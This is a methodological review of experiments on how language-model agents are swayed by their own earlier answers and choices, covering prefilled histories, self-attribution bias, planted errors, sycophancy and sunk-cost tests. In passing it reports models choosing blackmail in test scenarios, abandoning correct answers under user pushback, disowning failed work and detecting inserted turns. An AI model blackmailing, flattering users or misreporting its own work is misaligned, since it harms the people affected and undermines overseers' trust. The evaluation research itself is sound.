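A model may write an idea again after it is deleted from the model's reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many times the reasoning must be resampled before an idea stays out of it. An evaluator who hides an agent's earlier plan should check whether the agent restates it before making the choice being tested.

**A neutral history of equal length** avoids another side effect of deletion, a shorter context. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced histories with neutral text of the same length. This had an effect of +0.26 on tasks that involve actions (interval 0.16 to 0.38) and +0.14 on database tasks (0.02 to 0.28), while the interval for turning data into text included zero. Because the length did not change, a shorter context could not explain these effects. A neutral history can also match the original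 in features other than length. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which measures how a record of good or bad deeds affects a model's next choice, uses a neutral history with the same actor. A test for sunk costs needs an even closer match, such as two records of equally long dead ends that differ only in which option the work was for.

A neutral arm also shows the direction of each effect. If the invented agent picks Alder in 70% of runs after a neutral history, a record of choosing Alder raises that rate by 15 points, to 85%, and a record of choosing Birch lowers it by 25 points, to 45%.

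**Changing the author** of the earlier choice separates the agent's attachment to its own choices from deference to any earlier recommendation. If the agent follows a colleague's choice of Alder just as closely, the effect is not specific to its own past. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, and varied both who appeared to have produced each action and who really had. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect on its ratings, but placing the same action in the model's own earlier turn raised them, most of all when the model had just generated the action itself. A test that only tells the agent "you chose this" may therefore miss an effect that would appear if the choice were in the agent's own earlier turn.

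**Counterbalancing the order of the options** means listing each library first in half of the runs. This cancels a preference for one position on average, but it can hide the fact that a model is ignoring the content of the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws under each order. Averaging the two orders gave 50%, the same result a neutral model would give. In a history test, a model like this would give the same letter after either history, so the measured effect would be zero only because the model ignored the options. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of items on which a model's most frequent letter stays the same when the options are swapped. For Claude Opus 4.8, that share fell from 61% to 22% when they changed how they accessed the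 model and let it reason.

If an agent chooses the library Alder by answering "A" and later answers "A" again, it may be repeating its choice of library or just the letter. Listing Alder as option B in the later question separates these explanations, because an agent repeating the library would answer "B" and an agent repeating the letter would answer "A".

An evaluator can test the effect of an earlier choice with a single follow-up question or over a whole run. A single question takes little compute, so the evaluator can ask it thousands of times, and little else can change between the two choices. A whole run shows whether a small effect grows or fades over many steps, but it mixes the effect of seeing the first choice in the history with the effect of the files and errors that choice leaves behind. To isolate the first effect, the evaluator can give both arms the same files and vary only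 the history.

Randomising once per run gives only one comparison from each expensive run. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomises at every eligible point within a run, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to review a proposed tool call or execute it directly. Earlier interventions can affect which situations the agent reaches later, but each new toss has a known probability given everything that has happened so far. An evaluator studying history effects could use the same method to show or hide a past decision each time a related one comes up. This estimates how seeing the past decision affects the agent's later decisions in many different situations. Assigning the first choice once and letting the run finish is a simpler way to learn how that choice affects the end state.

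In either design, the evaluator should not discard runs because of what happened after the assignment. For example, keeping only runs in which the first library worked well would select different kinds of tasks in the two arms and undo the randomisation.

### Percentage points, log-odds and sample size

A difference in percentage points measures how many decisions an earlier choice changes, so it is the better main figure for a developer deciding whether to intervene. But it depends heavily on how close the agent already was to certainty, because a probability of 0.95 can rise by at most 5 points.

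Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's, have no such ceiling. They are better for testing whether a history has a similar effect on easy and hard choices, or on different models. Suppose that, in the invented example, a record of choosing Alder adds 1 to the log-odds of Alder on every task.

| Tasks | Chance of Alder without the record | With the record | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
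|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lean to Alder | 0.95 | 0.981 | 3.1 | 1.00 |
| Nearly even | 0.45 | 0.690 | 24.0 | 1.00 |
| Both kinds pooled | 0.70 | 0.835 | 13.5 | 0.78 |

The same pull moves nearly even choices almost eight times as far in percentage points. As the pooled row shows, averaging probabilities across tasks before converting them to log-odds makes the pull look smaller than it is on any task, so the evaluator should calculate log-odds within each task and then average them. *Echoes of Deeds* defines effects on both scales. It reads the probabilities from the scores that the model assigns to each option's label, which detects shifts too small to change the model's answer. If the evaluator has only sampled answers, a task on which every run picks Alder has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator needs more runs or a statistical model that pools information across tasks.

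In the randomised example above, the arms differ by 40 points, or 1.94 in log-odds. Compared with the neutral arm at 70%, the record of Birch has an effect of 1.05 in log-odds and the record of Alder has an effect of 0.89. The difference between the two effects looks much larger in percentage points, at 25 against 15, mostly because there was little room above 70%.

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect. When choices are close to evenly split, *n* runs per arm give a 95% interval of about ±1.96 × √(0.5/*n*) around the difference between two arms. Won and colleagues used 40 draws per item, which gives an interval of about ±16 percentage points for a single proportion near one half and about ±22 points for a difference between two such arms. With 200 runs per arm, the interval for the difference narrows to about ±10 points, and reaching ±5 takes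 about 770. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points requires nearly 1,600 runs per arm.

Those figures apply only if every run is independent, and more runs cannot make up for too few tasks. If the true effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, an estimate of the average effect for tasks in general, based on ten tasks, has a standard error of at least 20/√10, or 6.3 points. Once each task has a reasonable number of runs, new tasks are a better use of the budget than more runs.

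### Threats to validity

A prefilled history can understate the effect of a genuine one. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of four models in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated blackmail. These were edits to reasoning in progress, and edits to earlier turns may have different effects. Still, a null result from handwritten history alone is weak evidence that earlier choices don't matter.

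Models also respond differently to their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that trained chat models had lower entropy when continuing their own responses than when continuing another model's responses to the same prompts. Entropy is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. We might therefore learn little about how a large model responds to its own work by testing a small model on borrowed text. Randomly assigning the prefilled choice does not solve this, because if a model nearly always picks Alder, a prefilled choice of Birch is less like its own text than a prefilled choice of Alder.

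Some models notice the substitution. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted invented answers to harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual preference, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. Whether the model noticed an insertion was largely separate from whether it resisted it. When the researchers invented a complete earlier turn, the model returned to its usual answer without flagging the turn in 28% of cases, and flagged the turn but followed it anyway in 4%.

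That return to the usual answer may reflect a stable preference rather than suspicion. In all eight models tested, the odds of resistance were between 6.5 and 32.4 times as high when the invented text opposed the model's preference as when it agreed. Wang and colleagues had deliberately kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. A history test limited to such questions would probably find small effects, so the test should also include choices on which the model is close to undecided.

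The evaluator can make the model less likely to suspect that someone else wrote an earlier turn by matching the model's own style and inspecting the raw request. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the testing software had added hidden tags to earlier messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign of who wrote the text. Some models were also more willing to say they had written successful coding runs than failed ones, which is a particular problem for tests in which the history records wasted work. Asking the model whether it wrote the earlier turn is worthwhile, but only after the choice under test, because a warning beforehand increased both detection and false alarms. Runs in which the model says no should stay in the main analysis, since models may deny making one assigned choice more often than the other.

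Missing responses cause similar trouble when they are more common in one arm. Suppose all 200 runs with a record of Alder give an answer, and 170 pick Alder. Of the 200 runs with a record of Birch, 40 return an objection to the history or nothing at all, and 72 of the other 160 pick Alder. Excluding those 40 runs, the share picking Alder is 85% in the first arm and 45% in the second, the same 40-point effect as before. But if all 40 would have picked Alder, the second figure would be 56%, and if none would have, it would be 36%. The true effect could lie between 29 and 49 points, before allowing for sampling error.

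Missing runs are common. The length-matched comparison in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* uses 264 of the 300 trajectories selected for it in advance. Won and colleagues found that one model returned empty answers when given no reasoning budget, and that a bug in the answer parser had created a false appearance of neutrality. An evaluator should count refusals, empty replies and unreadable answers separately for each arm, and report how much the result would change if all the missing runs had gone one way or the other.

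## Measuring how strongly models stick to their earlier answers

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) described how one early mistake in a model's reply can lead to more. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models often began with a wrong "yes" or "no" and then invented support for it, for example by listing factors that the number does not have. When shown the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Both models are long out of date, and the experiment did not measure how much a first answer affects a later decision.

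### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues measured this influence in July 2025 by comparing runs that showed a model its first answer with runs that hid it. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. In a second turn, the model received advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The model then gave a final answer.

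Each question had 36 versions, one for every combination of two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in every version. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown.

These averages combine results from very different kinds of advice. When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed that answer only under opposing advice, and then 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when it could not see the answer. Blank advice gives the cleanest measure of the history effect. With blank advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see, but the averages imply that it changed about 12% of the answers it could not see. Those changes came from random sampling and small differences between the prompts.

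Across all conditions, showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to an option, rescaled to match how often the model was right. Confidence should have stayed about the same, because the question is still in the context and seeing the first answer gives the model almost no new information. The increase is choice-supportive bias, which is greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it.

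### A benchmark for changing one's mind

To judge how far the advice should have moved the model, Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its first answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, the model's confidence should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

With two options, a model that has 0.80 confidence in its answer and receives opposing advice of 70% accuracy should lower its confidence to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own initial confidence.

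Gemma switched far too readily when its answer was hidden. Advice that is 50% accurate is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma followed it more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. For advice that was 60% and 70% accurate, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96, when they should have been 0.60 and 0.70. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.10 times for supporting advice.

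The table gives the average gap between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the benchmark. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposes | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Under opposing advice, Gemma came closer to the benchmark when it could see its answer, because its two errors shifted its confidence in opposite directions. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.80, or log-odds of 1.39. Seeing its own answer adds 1 to the log-odds, and the model gives opposing advice twice the proper weight. Advice of 70% accuracy should subtract 0.85 but instead subtracts 1.69, so the two errors nearly cancel.

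- With its answer shown and no advice, its confidence rises to 0.92, although it has learned nothing.
- With its answer hidden and opposing advice, its confidence falls to 0.42, and it switches when it should not.
- With its answer shown and opposing advice, its confidence is 0.67, close to the correct 0.63.

Hiding the earlier answer would remove this model's choice-supportive bias but leave it more exposed to bad advice.

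Three other models also changed their answers less when they could see them.

| Model | Average fall in changes when the answer is shown | Changes under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changes under opposing advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

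The difference was most striking in GPT-4o. With blank advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden from it and only 0.7% when they were visible. Under opposing advice, it abandoned most of its answers whether or not it could see them. A fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, did not follow the advice at all, so the researchers could not analyse it further.

### Copying, context and ownership

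Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was copying its visible answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its correct answer in place. Gemma was therefore reading the question, although it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

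Text in the context might also outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The effect was about as large as before. Gemma changed its first answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was shown.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed that answer in 31.3% of cases when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from a drive to stay consistent with one's own answers. However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma, so this may account for some of the difference.

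Even so, the result is odd as a response to evidence. Only Gemma's own answer made it less likely to switch, although a second model's answer was new information and its own was not. Khullar and colleagues found that models can also judge the same work more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn.

Psychologists also use "choice-supportive bias" to mean a distortion in how people remember their options. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more readily models credited positive features to an option they had chosen than to one they had rejected. The gap was 0.32 for GPT-4o mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3-235B and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1. An agent with this bias could remember the library Alder as better than the agent's own test results showed.

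Zhuang and colleagues then trained the models on 2,500 examples. Some required answers based only on the stated facts, and others asked the models to judge the same feature in a chosen and a rejected option. This training shrank the gaps to between −0.07 and 0.03. Prompt instructions reduced the gaps less reliably. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved the gap in GPT-4o mini but quadrupled it in Qwen3-235B.

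### Wrong answers planted in the conversation

Sticking to an earlier answer is most harmful when that answer is wrong. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with ten models, on ten tasks that included spatial reasoning, coding, multiple-choice tests and open-ended questions. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong answer. In others, the researchers prefilled the history so that the model had already given it one or more times. The user never objected and only asked the question again.

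They tested three commercial models on 43 spatial reasoning problems, usually planting the mistake each model made most often. They also asked the models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff, and planted the view that the model usually rejected. The table shows accuracy on the problems and the share of responses that went against the model's usual view. When the planted answer was in the model's own turns, it appeared twice.

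| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, nothing planted | 45.6% | 84.6% | 64.9% |
| Accuracy, error in the model's own turns | 16.6% | 79.3% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy, error from the user | 17.9% | 68.6% | 41.3% |
| Reversed view, nothing planted | 1.8% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Reversed view, opposite view in the model's own turns | 20.9% | 39.5% | 22.9% |
| Reversed view, opposite view from the user | 19.6% | 24.6% | 9.0% |

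Nam and colleagues report that accuracy on the spatial problems fell by 37% when the error was in the model's own turns and by 39% when it came from the user. These are relative falls, averaged over the three models. The absolute falls were 20 and 22 percentage points. The results varied widely between models. When the error was in the model's own turns, GPT-4.1 lost 64% of its accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 6%.

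Nam and colleagues report that scores on coding problems fell by 36% after five planted failures and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. They plot the scores without listing them, so the falls in percentage points are unclear. Each model was also tested only on problems it had failed on its first try, so the scores are unsuitable for comparing models.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted planted errors best on the spatial problems but reversed its view most often on the controversial claims. It may have been able to check a spatial answer by working it out again, which is not possible for a disputed opinion. In all three models, a view planted in the model's own turns caused more reversals than the same view stated by the user.

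The effect grows with the number of times a wrong answer appears in a model's earlier turns. Three small open-weight models showed this on six multiple-choice tests, with up to five copies of the wrong answer.

| Model | Average score, no planted error | One error | Five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% |

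One planted error lowered the score by 10% to 42% relative to the score with no planted error, and five copies lowered it by 24% to 62%. In each model, the four additional copies lowered the score by a further 8 to 10 percentage points. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors because its own earlier errors are in the context, but here the context repeated the same question and the same wrong answer.

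Nam and colleagues compared these scores with runs that had no earlier turns, so a longer context could explain part of the loss, but not all of it. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four options each, so a model that ignored the planted error and guessed wrongly would match the error a third of the time. After two planted copies, between 45% and 87% of the wrong answers matched it, depending on the model. After ten copies, 75% to 99% did. Qwen3-4B scored 15% on these questions after five copies, which is worse than random guessing.

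Being able to solve a problem protected some models against planted errors more than others. Nam and colleagues stress that a model's accuracy on a problem before an error was planted only weakly predicted its accuracy afterwards. This holds for GPT-4.1 and most of the small models, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the rank correlation between the two accuracies was at least 0.70. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.52 when the error was in the model's own turns and 0.74 when it came from the user.

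A planted answer can narrow what a model does next even when it isn't wrong. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49.4 different responses in 50 attempts. After it was shown five copies of one of its own responses, the average fell to 7.9. GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48.5 to 45.6. In a coding test with five problems, five copies of a correct program led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the problems. This narrowing is a problem when an agent has been asked for alternatives, even if its first idea was sound.

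### Training on planted errors

Nam and colleagues also tried a remedy using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. They planted errors in the training prompts, so the model earned its reward only if it answered correctly despite them. They compared this with the same training without planted errors, using the three small models from the table above.

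Accuracy was reportedly higher after training on planted errors than after ordinary training, by a relative 43% when the errors were in the model's own turns and 60% when they were in the user's. For errors in the model's own turns, however, the paper's results average about 41% after ordinary training and 56% after training on planted errors, a relative gain of 38% rather than 43%. For user errors, the averages are 33% and 52%, which matches the reported 60%.

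Ordinary training badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B, and this inflates the second gain. When the user made a wrong suggestion, the model's score on a science test fell from 72% before any training to 14% after ordinary training. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained almost nothing on the science and general knowledge tests but improved by 18 to 21 points on tests of social reasoning.

The gains did not reliably carry over to the models' own errors. Nam and colleagues let each model attempt a question three times with its previous attempts in the context. Across three models and two tests, training on planted errors beat ordinary training by more than two points in only one of the six comparisons. The researchers distinguish keeping an ability despite a misleading context from being able to solve a problem after just failing it, and their training mainly helped with the first. A model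 could also do well on the planted-error tests by discounting everything in its earlier turns, so a fair evaluation should also include correct earlier answers.

Models can also get into this position without an experimenter's help. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which the user revealed a task piece by piece. As Nam and colleagues summarise the work, models often failed to notice that information was missing and answered too early. By the last turn they had all the information they needed, but their earlier wrong answers still made the final one less accurate. For example, an agent might recommend Alder after the user's first message and stay with it when the user says in the third message that the charts must work with screen readers. If the agent had asked about requirements first, it would have had no early answer to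 stick to.

### How a model can be both stubborn and sycophantic

Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want. A model can be sycophantic and still give its own earlier answer too much weight, if it gives opposition even more. GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer when nothing opposed it, but usually changed it when something did.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the two tendencies separately in eleven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They replayed short transcripts about 760,000 times. Each transcript contained a question, an answer the model had committed to, one line of pushback from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control left out only the pushback. Nine of the eleven models did little or no reasoning before answering, so agents that reason at length may behave differently.

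The controls show how firmly models hold an answer when the user doesn't dispute it. Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 70% of fresh attempts and wrong in 30%, and the transcript records the answer "wrong". If the recorded answer had no influence, the model would return to "acceptable" 70% of the time. Huang and Zhang tested nine recent models on short moral stories, using for each model only the 26 to 50 stories on which its fresh answers had varied. The models returned to their usual verdict only 0.53 times as often as they would have without any influence from the recorded answer, and 0.37 to 0.40 times as often when the transcript also included a written rationale. In the example, the model would return to "acceptable" about 37% of the time after a bare verdict and 26% to 28% of the time after a rationale.

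A rationale protected answers much less against pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, it reduced the additional answer changes by only 3.1 percentage points (interval 1.8 to 4.3). Filler text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of that protection. How firmly a model holds an answer without pushback therefore does not reliably predict whether it will keep that answer when challenged.

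How often a model changes its answer also depends on the kind of pushback. Some lines of pushback asserted the opposite verdict, while others disputed the answer without proposing another. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its answer by 38.1 points, while a mild dispute raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and the dispute by 21.7. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback had an average correlation of −0.01, so which model ranks as most sycophantic depends on the pushback used, even on one set of stories.

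Models' answers shifted most on questions where they were already undecided. The opposing opinion's effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's fresh answers were divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. Claude Sonnet 5's answers shifted by 25.5 points overall, by 91.7 points on its ten most divided stories, and by 17.5 points on stories where its fresh answers were unanimous. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift at any level of uncertainty. The figure for divided answers is the relevant one for an agent choosing between two libraries that suit the job almost equally well.

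Moral stories have no answer key, so a changed verdict cannot count as right or wrong. Huang and Zhang therefore also gave six of the models an arithmetic task, which required them to track two counters over many rounds and say whether one ended above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers, but for very different reasons.

Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation after pushback. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% in the control to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite lines of pushback, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the correct answer. An opposing opinion made it abandon wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing working, and the same opinion made it abandon right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Counting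 changed answers alone would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

Written working can also make a model more likely to keep a mistake. In a smaller experiment, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 an earlier turn containing a full calculation with one error. When the user disputed the answer, Sonnet gave up the wrong result 29 to 41 percentage points less often than when the turn stated only the wrong value. It still corrected the flawed calculation in 57% and 38% of replies under the two disputes. A correct calculation also made Sonnet more likely to keep a correct answer, but that result was inconclusive on new problems, and Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern under an opposing opinion. For a coding agent, whose history is full of its own working, this effect may matter more than that of simply having chosen an option.

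### Which older findings have faded

Results about particular models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They call a finding expired when the fitted effect has fallen to a fifth of its original size or less. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

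The expired findings include the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged and six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception. Older figures for how often models give in to a challenge are therefore not a reliable guide to new models. But an effect that has expired by this definition can still be strong in some models, which is consistent with results like those for Haiku 4.5. Models still have difficulty with instructions spread over several turns, though less than before.

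Models now adjust their praise to the user's stated preference more than the original study found, and models acting as judges favour their own output more than they used to. Queen and Zou's results therefore do not show a general decline in deference or in models' preference for their own work.

A fall in the number of abandoned answers is also ambiguous. A model may keep more of its correct answers because it checks them again, as Sonnet 4.6 often did, or because it gives more weight to anything it has already said, in which case it would keep more of its wrong answers too. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs to challenge both correct and wrong answers and repeat the test with the earlier answer hidden.

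## Measuring sunk-cost behaviour

Giving an answer takes a model almost no effort, so experiments on how models treat their earlier answers cannot show whether an agent also weighs the effort behind a choice. To test this, an experimenter has to vary how much has already been spent on an option while holding constant the remaining cost, the chance of success and the value of the result. Most experiments, including some of the best-known ones on people, do not do this.

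### Experiments on people

Many later studies build on a 1976 investment game by the organisational researcher Barry Staw. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted it for a language model. In Staw's game, business students playing a financial executive gave $10 million for research to one of two divisions. They then learned how that division had fared over five years, and split another $20 million between the two. In some versions, a predecessor had made the first decision. Students gave the original division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it.

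The first $10 million had already been spent in every version, so Staw's comparison measures the effect of having made the decision rather than any effect of the spending itself. It also has a selection problem like the one Chen and Risen found in free-choice experiments, because students who picked a division probably had a higher opinion of it than students who inherited one.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) varied the price of a season ticket. A ticket seller at a university theatre in Ohio charged the first 60 buyers $15, $13 or $8, in random order. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the $13 and $8 groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. All the buyers held the same tickets, so they had the same options from then on, which makes this the cleanest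 study of the set. But its evidence is modest, because both differences are significant only on a one-tailed test and the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one.

The effects in the questionnaires were larger. In one questionnaire, people imagined they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips fell on the same weekend, and neither ticket was refundable. Michigan was chosen by 33 of the 61 people.

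In another experiment by Arkes and Blumer, people imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just launched a better one. When the project was 90% complete and needed a last $1 million, 41 of 48 people chose to finish it. When work had not begun and the whole budget was $1 million, only 10 of 60 chose to start. But the same $1 million would get the first group a $10 million plane and the second group a $1 million plane. When Arkes and Blumer raised the second budget to $10 million, 10 of 60 people again said yes, but they had to pay ten times as much as the first group. A fairer comparison would offer the second group a plane that another firm had already brought to 90% completion.

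People with money in the project also rated its chance of financial success higher, at 41% against 34%. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether past spending raised that estimate and so led people to continue, or whether people raised the estimate to justify continuing.

They favour an explanation by the economist Richard Thaler, which starts from the idea that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing *x* dollars feels as bad as √*x*. A football game is worth 4 on this scale, and the snowstorm on the way there is as bad as losing $16. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent, because 4 − √16 = 0. Someone who paid $9 for the ticket adds the price to the storm, and compares

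Going: 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1

Staying home: −√9 = −3

so this person goes. The mistake lies in adding a past loss to a future one, and anyone who does that will make it whether or not the original decision was theirs. Arkes and Blumer themselves found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the effect.

### Investment decisions by language models

The most direct test is to add a sentence about past investment to a decision and see whether the answer changes. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in 12 conditions that varied the subject matter, the model's assigned personality and whether the prompt named the sunk-cost effect. With 160 responses per condition, the added sentence never changed how often the model chose to continue by more than 1.9 percentage points. The same paper puts the effect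 in people at about 35 percentage points.

The scenarios stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The model apparently almost never chose to continue, with or without the sentence. The result therefore rules out a human-sized effect in clear cases but is weaker evidence about close ones.

Barkett and colleagues ran four studies on OpenAI's o4-mini, with 6,500 trials in total. The first study followed Staw's design, with 500 trials in each of four conditions. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

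| Division's results so far | The model chose it | A predecessor chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, o4-mini gave less to a division it had chosen itself than to one it had not chosen, the reverse of what Staw found in students. Selection cannot explain this, since a model that picked a division for its prospects should have favoured it later. The wording of the prompts might explain it, because only the model that had made the first choice read that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which could have made it more cautious. The prompts also resemble a famous experiment closely enough that the model may have recognised it. The study found no extra commitment to the model's own choice, but it did not measure the effect of past spending, because the first $10 million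 had already been spent in every trial, as in Staw's game.

In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money. Barkett and colleagues treat the same percentages as support for the vice-president's plan and as support for escalation. These readings conflict when the plan is to move the money, so the percentages support few conclusions.

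The third study put two copies of the model into a three-round conversation after a first investment had gone badly. When the copies were peers who had to decide jointly, Barkett and colleagues report that they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one copy decided and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%). Both groups had the same past investment, so the difference comes from how the copies deliberated. Two peers who must agree may settle on the existing option, which would not require any concern for lost money.

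The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the average share for one division as 0.462 in the hierarchy and 0.992 between peers, which would average about 0.73, but it reports an overall average of 0.487. The two group shares are identical to the escalation rates, so they are probably an error in the table. A replication with the raw allocations would be useful before anyone designs a multi-agent system around the 99.2% escalation rate between peers.

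#### The identity study

In the fourth study, the prompt cast o4-mini as a vice-president who had championed a division for over two decades. The division was now failing, and the character's stock options depended on it. The character was also going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% of it in 97.45% of trials. Barkett and colleagues interpret this as escalation caused by identity and pressure.

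The model had made no earlier choice of its own. It read a description of someone else's career and made one decision in that role. Stock options are also a future payoff, so a selfish executive with no interest in the past could have good reason to prop up the division, which would be a conflict of interest with the company. The study also had no comparison group. It tested the allocations against an even split, which a neutral executive would have had no particular reason to choose.

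To measure sunk-cost behaviour with this story, an experimenter would keep the character and stock options the same in every trial and vary only how much money the division had already received, for instance $5 million or $500 million. The current study shows that o4-mini plays a compromised executive convincingly. That may matter to a developer who gives an agent a detailed persona, but it is not evidence that the agent protects its own past work.

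### A search agent with a dead end behind it

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested models in a setting closer to that of a working agent. They built collections of 19 to 29 invented documents, each a sentence or two long, and gave agents one tool to search them and another to open a document. Because the people and events were fictional, the models could not answer from memory.

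In one task, the agent had to name the organisation founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. One chain of four documents led to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. A second chain, unconnected to the answer, led from the event's organising committee to a different organisation. Xiao and Yu inserted ten search steps along the second chain into the agent's history as its own earlier turns, then let it make up to 12 tool calls. They counted a switch if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the first chain. For comparison, some runs had no history, and others had a neutral history of ten searches for unrelated documents, within 5% of the length of the second-chain history.

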